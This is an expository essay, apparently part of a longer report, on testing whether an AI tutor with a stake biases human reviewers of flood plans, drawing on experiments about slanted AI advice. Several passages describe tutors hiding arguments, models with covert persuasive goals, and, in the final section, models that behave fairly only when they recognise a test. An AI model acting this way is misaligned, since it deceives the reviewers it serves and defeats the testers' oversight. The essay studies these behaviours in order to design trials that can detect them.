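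Telling models to be neutral may not reduce their preference for themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested how readily models linked favourable words with their own name or a rival's. Adding an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" made very little difference.

### Rival tutors with opposed stakes

If a neutral tutor is hard to achieve, the organisers could instead use two biased ones, one that gains when reviewers approve a plan and one that gains when they reject it. Economists have studied when this works better.

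Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), added a second expert to the cheap-talk setting in which a biased teacher can send only vague reports. The decision maker hears one expert and then the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helps. For example, two tutors that both want the flood plan approved have no reason to correct each other's exaggerations. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. One round still doesn't reveal everything, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

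Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for using rivals, which is that someone has to work to find the arguments. In a simplified version of their model, looking for a good argument on one side takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The organisers can observe only the verdict, so they reward a single tutor whenever its lessons move the reviewer away from even odds, in either direction. If the tutor searches one side, it gets the reward 40% of the time. If it searches both, it gets the reward only when exactly one search succeeds, because two successes cancel out. This happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 12.5 units to justify it. At that minimum, a tutor that searches both sides expects to get 6 units for 2 units of effort.

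Now suppose two rivals each search one side, and each earns a reward when the verdict goes its way. A rival that searches wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and one that doesn't search never wins. A reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two together expect to earn only 2 units for the same work. If searches succeeded more than half the time, the single tutor would do worse by searching the second side, whatever the reward. The tutor could also search both sides and hide one of the arguments it finds, which is selective teaching. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that experts who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, and that a decision maker does best with partisans on opposite sides.

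The cost advantage disappears for concepts that the organisers know how to test, because they can reward a tutor for what the reviewer learns about each one instead of relying on the verdict. Rivals are more useful when nobody can say in advance what a complete course should contain, because each rival has a reason to search for what the other left out. Assigning the roles should be fairly easy, since Pradhan and colleagues found that models argue an assigned side at nearly full strength.

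Giving the rivals equal time can hide that one side has far more to teach. With six concepts for the flood plan and six against, two lessons from each rival leave the reviewer at 50%, as they should, whereas a neutral random draw of four would be lopsided 55% of the time. But if the plan were bad, with three concepts for it and nine against, all twelve lessons would take her estimate down to 1.5%. Two lessons from each rival would still leave her at 50%, while a random draw of four would lean against the plan 76% of the time. The organisers could correct this by having each rival submit all its lessons and telling the reviewer how many from each she hasn't seen. After four lessons, she would learn that one remained in favour and seven against.

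A shared interest can defeat the scheme. Suppose the opposing tutor earns 1 point if the reviewer rejects the plan, and a lesson on software failure would raise the chance of rejection from 50% to 80%, an expected gain of 0.3 points. But the tutor also values automated floodgates at 2 points, and the lesson would lower the chance that the city ever installs them from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of 0.8 points. So it doesn't teach the lesson, and the tutor on the other side has no reason to mention the risk either. They still argue hard about embankments and flood peaks, and the reviewer could easily take their disagreement as evidence that she has heard everything.

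To guard against this, the organisers should choose rival systems with different lineages and test both for shared preferences, especially about AI itself. They should also give part of the opposing side to downstream towns, whose residents have no interest in protecting the reputation of automated gates.

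## Testing whether the teaching moved the verdict

The people running the reviews can measure how much a tutor's lessons change what reviewers decide by assigning tutors to reviewers at random and comparing the verdicts. Testing the lessons alone doesn't show this, because a slanted course may have little effect on sceptical reviewers, and a fair one may be too hard to follow.

Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing a separated AI teacher with one that also proposes the plan. However, many experiments on slanted AI advice give some idea of how to run such a trial and how large a shift to expect.

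### Three groups of reviewers

The testers randomly assign each reviewer to the separated tutor, a tutor run by the proposer, or no tutor. All three groups get the same plans, documents and time.

The test includes a group without a tutor because even a neutral tutor may move people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, so the liberal version seemed to have no effect by comparison. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what people would have concluded by themselves.

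Some of the plans should have flaws that the testers know about. The testers can plant these, but a tutor run by the proposer has little reason to hide a flaw that someone else inserted. A better test uses plans that the proposer wrote and that failed in a flood simulator. Reviewers shouldn't know which plans are flawed or which tutor they have, since mock jurors gave blinded experts more credence whether or not the experts were right.

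Suppose reviewers approve 50% of plans with one tutor and 65% with another. If each reviewer judges one plan, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 0.50 and 0.65, *n* is about 170, or 510 reviewers for all three groups. Smaller shifts need far more people. A rise from 50% to 60% needs about 390 per group, and a rise to 55% needs nearly 1,600.

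The testers should count every reviewer in her assigned group, even if she ignored the tutor. In a trial of AI advice, only about 70% of physicians consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Dropping the rest would mix the effect of the advice with differences between people who seek advice and those who don't.

### Which tutor is right

A difference in approval rates shows that the choice of tutor affects verdicts, but not which tutor is right. We can find that out from the plans with known flaws. Suppose half the plans are flawed and the trial gives these results.

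| Group | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | All plans approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 55% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Separated tutor | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Proposer's tutor | 75% | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Reviewers learned something from the proposer's tutor, since they did better than the group without a tutor, but it also made them more likely to approve flawed plans. The separated tutor would have looked useless from approval rates alone, because its group approved as many plans as the group without a tutor.

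The same 65% approval rate could also reflect better judgment by the reviewers whom the proposer's tutor taught. If they had approved 90% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones, 75% of their verdicts would have been correct. The city might then prefer that tutor, unless approving a flawed plan is much worse than rejecting a sound one.

In a similar trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) randomly gave reviewers at a general medical journal a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, then sent them papers with deliberate errors. The two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group, and were more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%). Because the papers all had errors, the trial couldn't show whether training also makes reviewers harsher on sound papers. A test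 of plan reviewers should therefore include sound plans as well as flawed ones.

The benefit of training was no longer apparent six months later, so testers should repeat the trial if reviewers serve for longer than that.

### When the verdicts are the same

If both tutors' groups approve 50% of plans, the proposer's tutor may have no tilt, or the trial may be too small to detect one. With 170 reviewers in each group, the true difference could be as large as about 11 percentage points in either direction. The testers should decide in advance the smallest tilt that would matter to them, then check whether the results rule out a tilt of that size.

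Both tutors may also lean the same way, even if they come from different companies. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to models from five other companies. Three AI judges, which agreed with one another only loosely, classified the answers. All six sets, including ChatGPT's original answers, contained more liberal than conservative answers, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

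If two tutors share a bias that pushes reviewers towards approval, both tutored groups will approve more flawed plans than the group without a tutor. But if both tutors leave out the same concept, all three groups may miss the same flaw equally often. The testers can detect this only for flaws they already know about.

### What a small panel can do

Few cities could find 510 people qualified to judge a flood plan, but each expert can judge many plans. One expert's verdicts tend to be correlated, because some experts are stricter than others. If that correlation is 0.1, the formula for effective votes gives 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), so 40 verdicts from one expert carry as much information as about 8 from different people. If each expert judged 40 plans, the trial would need 21 experts per group instead of 170.

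The test needs even fewer experts if each one learns from both tutors, because her strictness then affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If each expert reviews 20 plans after each tutor's lessons, about eight experts could be enough, as long as the lessons affect them all to a similar degree. An expert can't unlearn a lesson, so the tutors have to teach her different subjects. Half the experts might learn about tributaries from the separated tutor and embankments from the proposer's tutor, and the other half would do the reverse.

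Medical researchers have used small panels to measure the effect of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. A tutor could build trust in the same way over several fair reviews, so a trial should also include reviewers who have used it for some time.

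The physicians' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases each. Half could consult ordinary advice from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the flawed advice lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how to use AI critically. Without an untrained group, the trial can't rule out that the training helped somewhat, but the training did not prevent the drop in scores.

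Advice from a good system can do much more good than harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which AI help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and reduced accuracy in only 0.6%. Testers who used only flawed plans would miss this kind of benefit.

### How far slanted advice moves people

The studies of doctors tested mistakes, whereas a tutor with a stake has a reason to push in a particular direction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave AI systems a randomly assigned commercial stake. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers each chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so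 someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
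| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, but it still worked better than placement alone. These large effects may not carry over to serious decisions, because the choice mattered little to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book, only about a third kept the book.

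Aldahoul and colleagues came closest to the three-group trial. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with a model told to argue one side, a model with a known lean but no such instruction, or a balanced model, or to no conversation. Participants didn't know which kind of model they had. Models told to argue a side moved opinions towards that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without that instruction. Opinions after talking with the balanced model were statistically indistinguishable from those after no conversation.

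A tutor with a stake may have a hidden goal even though it has been told to stay truthful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) included this case in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. Some participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. Others talked with a version told to use manipulative tactics, and a comparison group read information cards. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiments measured the effect of conversation beyond that of slanted reading. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting such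 tactics in a tutor's lessons can't replace comparing reviewers' verdicts.

People often follow advice only partly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one tutor recommended spending 30 percentage points more of a flood budget on walls than another did, and reviewers responded similarly, their allocations would differ by about 11 points.

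### Studies that found little or no effect

In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, models that leaned liberal or conservative without being instructed to had no detectable effect on opinions, even though the researchers had picked the most liberal and most conservative models they could find on each topic. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. A tutor's mild preference may therefore do little harm where reviewers already know the subject. Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that people can still be swayed on unfamiliar topics, since deliberately biased models also influenced participants with no prior knowledge of the topic. No experiment seems to have tested an uninstructed preference on concepts that are new to the learner.

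In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants gave an average of £25.80 after talking with GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking with another person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a drop of up to about £10 after AI advice would fit the data. The AI had no goal and mostly went along with what people already wanted, so the result is weak evidence about how a tutor that favours one verdict would affect people.

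### Telling reviewers about the stake

Disclosing the stake is easier than removing it, but may not work. In the bookshop experiment, the share of people who chose sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reduction of about 12 points would also fit the data, but even that would have left nearly half of participants choosing sponsored books.

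Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot told to take their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who didn't see the banner, but they felt about as sure they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction in how right people felt.

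A warning about bias can also make accurate arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT argued truthfully for the view most economists share. A strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and the share who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, people who had seen the warning argued back more. In a plan review, a similar warning might lead reviewers to reject sound lessons along with slanted ones.

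These warnings may have had different effects because Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot told people what they wanted to hear, while ChatGPT contradicted them. Testers could find out how disclosure affects plan reviews by telling a random half of each tutor's reviewers who runs the tutor. A useful disclosure would lower approval of flawed plans much more than approval of sound ones.

Showing the AI's reasons doesn't seem to help people resist poor advice either. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference in Choi and colleagues' experiment. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse after a biased AI answer. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect, although the estimate was very imprecise.

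Testers also can't rely on asking reviewers whether they felt steered. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. The participants often missed flattery and other subtle tactics or saw them as normal. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people rated advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative.

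### When the tutor recognises the trial

An AI tutor that recognises it is being tested may teach fairly only until the test ends. Højmark and colleagues' models, for instance, sided with the user when they concluded that they were being evaluated.

A model may also behave differently in tests without intending to fool the testers. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to real participants, it suggested about £37 on average. Pradhan and colleagues found that models followed a user's leaning less closely when the user faced the decision personally than when the question was hypothetical.

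The testers can therefore run the trial within real reviews. Random assignment doesn't require unusual requests to a tutor, and the city can let only the separated tutor's reviewers decide what gets built. But a tutor might recognise the plans with known flaws, as analysts in Houston recognised some of the decoys.

Suppose that, compared with the separated tutor, the proposer's tutor raises approval by 2 percentage points on the test plans but by 15 points on real plans. The real plans may be harder to judge, which would give any tutor more influence. But the tutor may also have recognised the test plans and taught differently, so the testers should compare its lessons on both kinds. They should also keep the verdicts on real plans, because floods will eventually show which of the plans the city built were sound.
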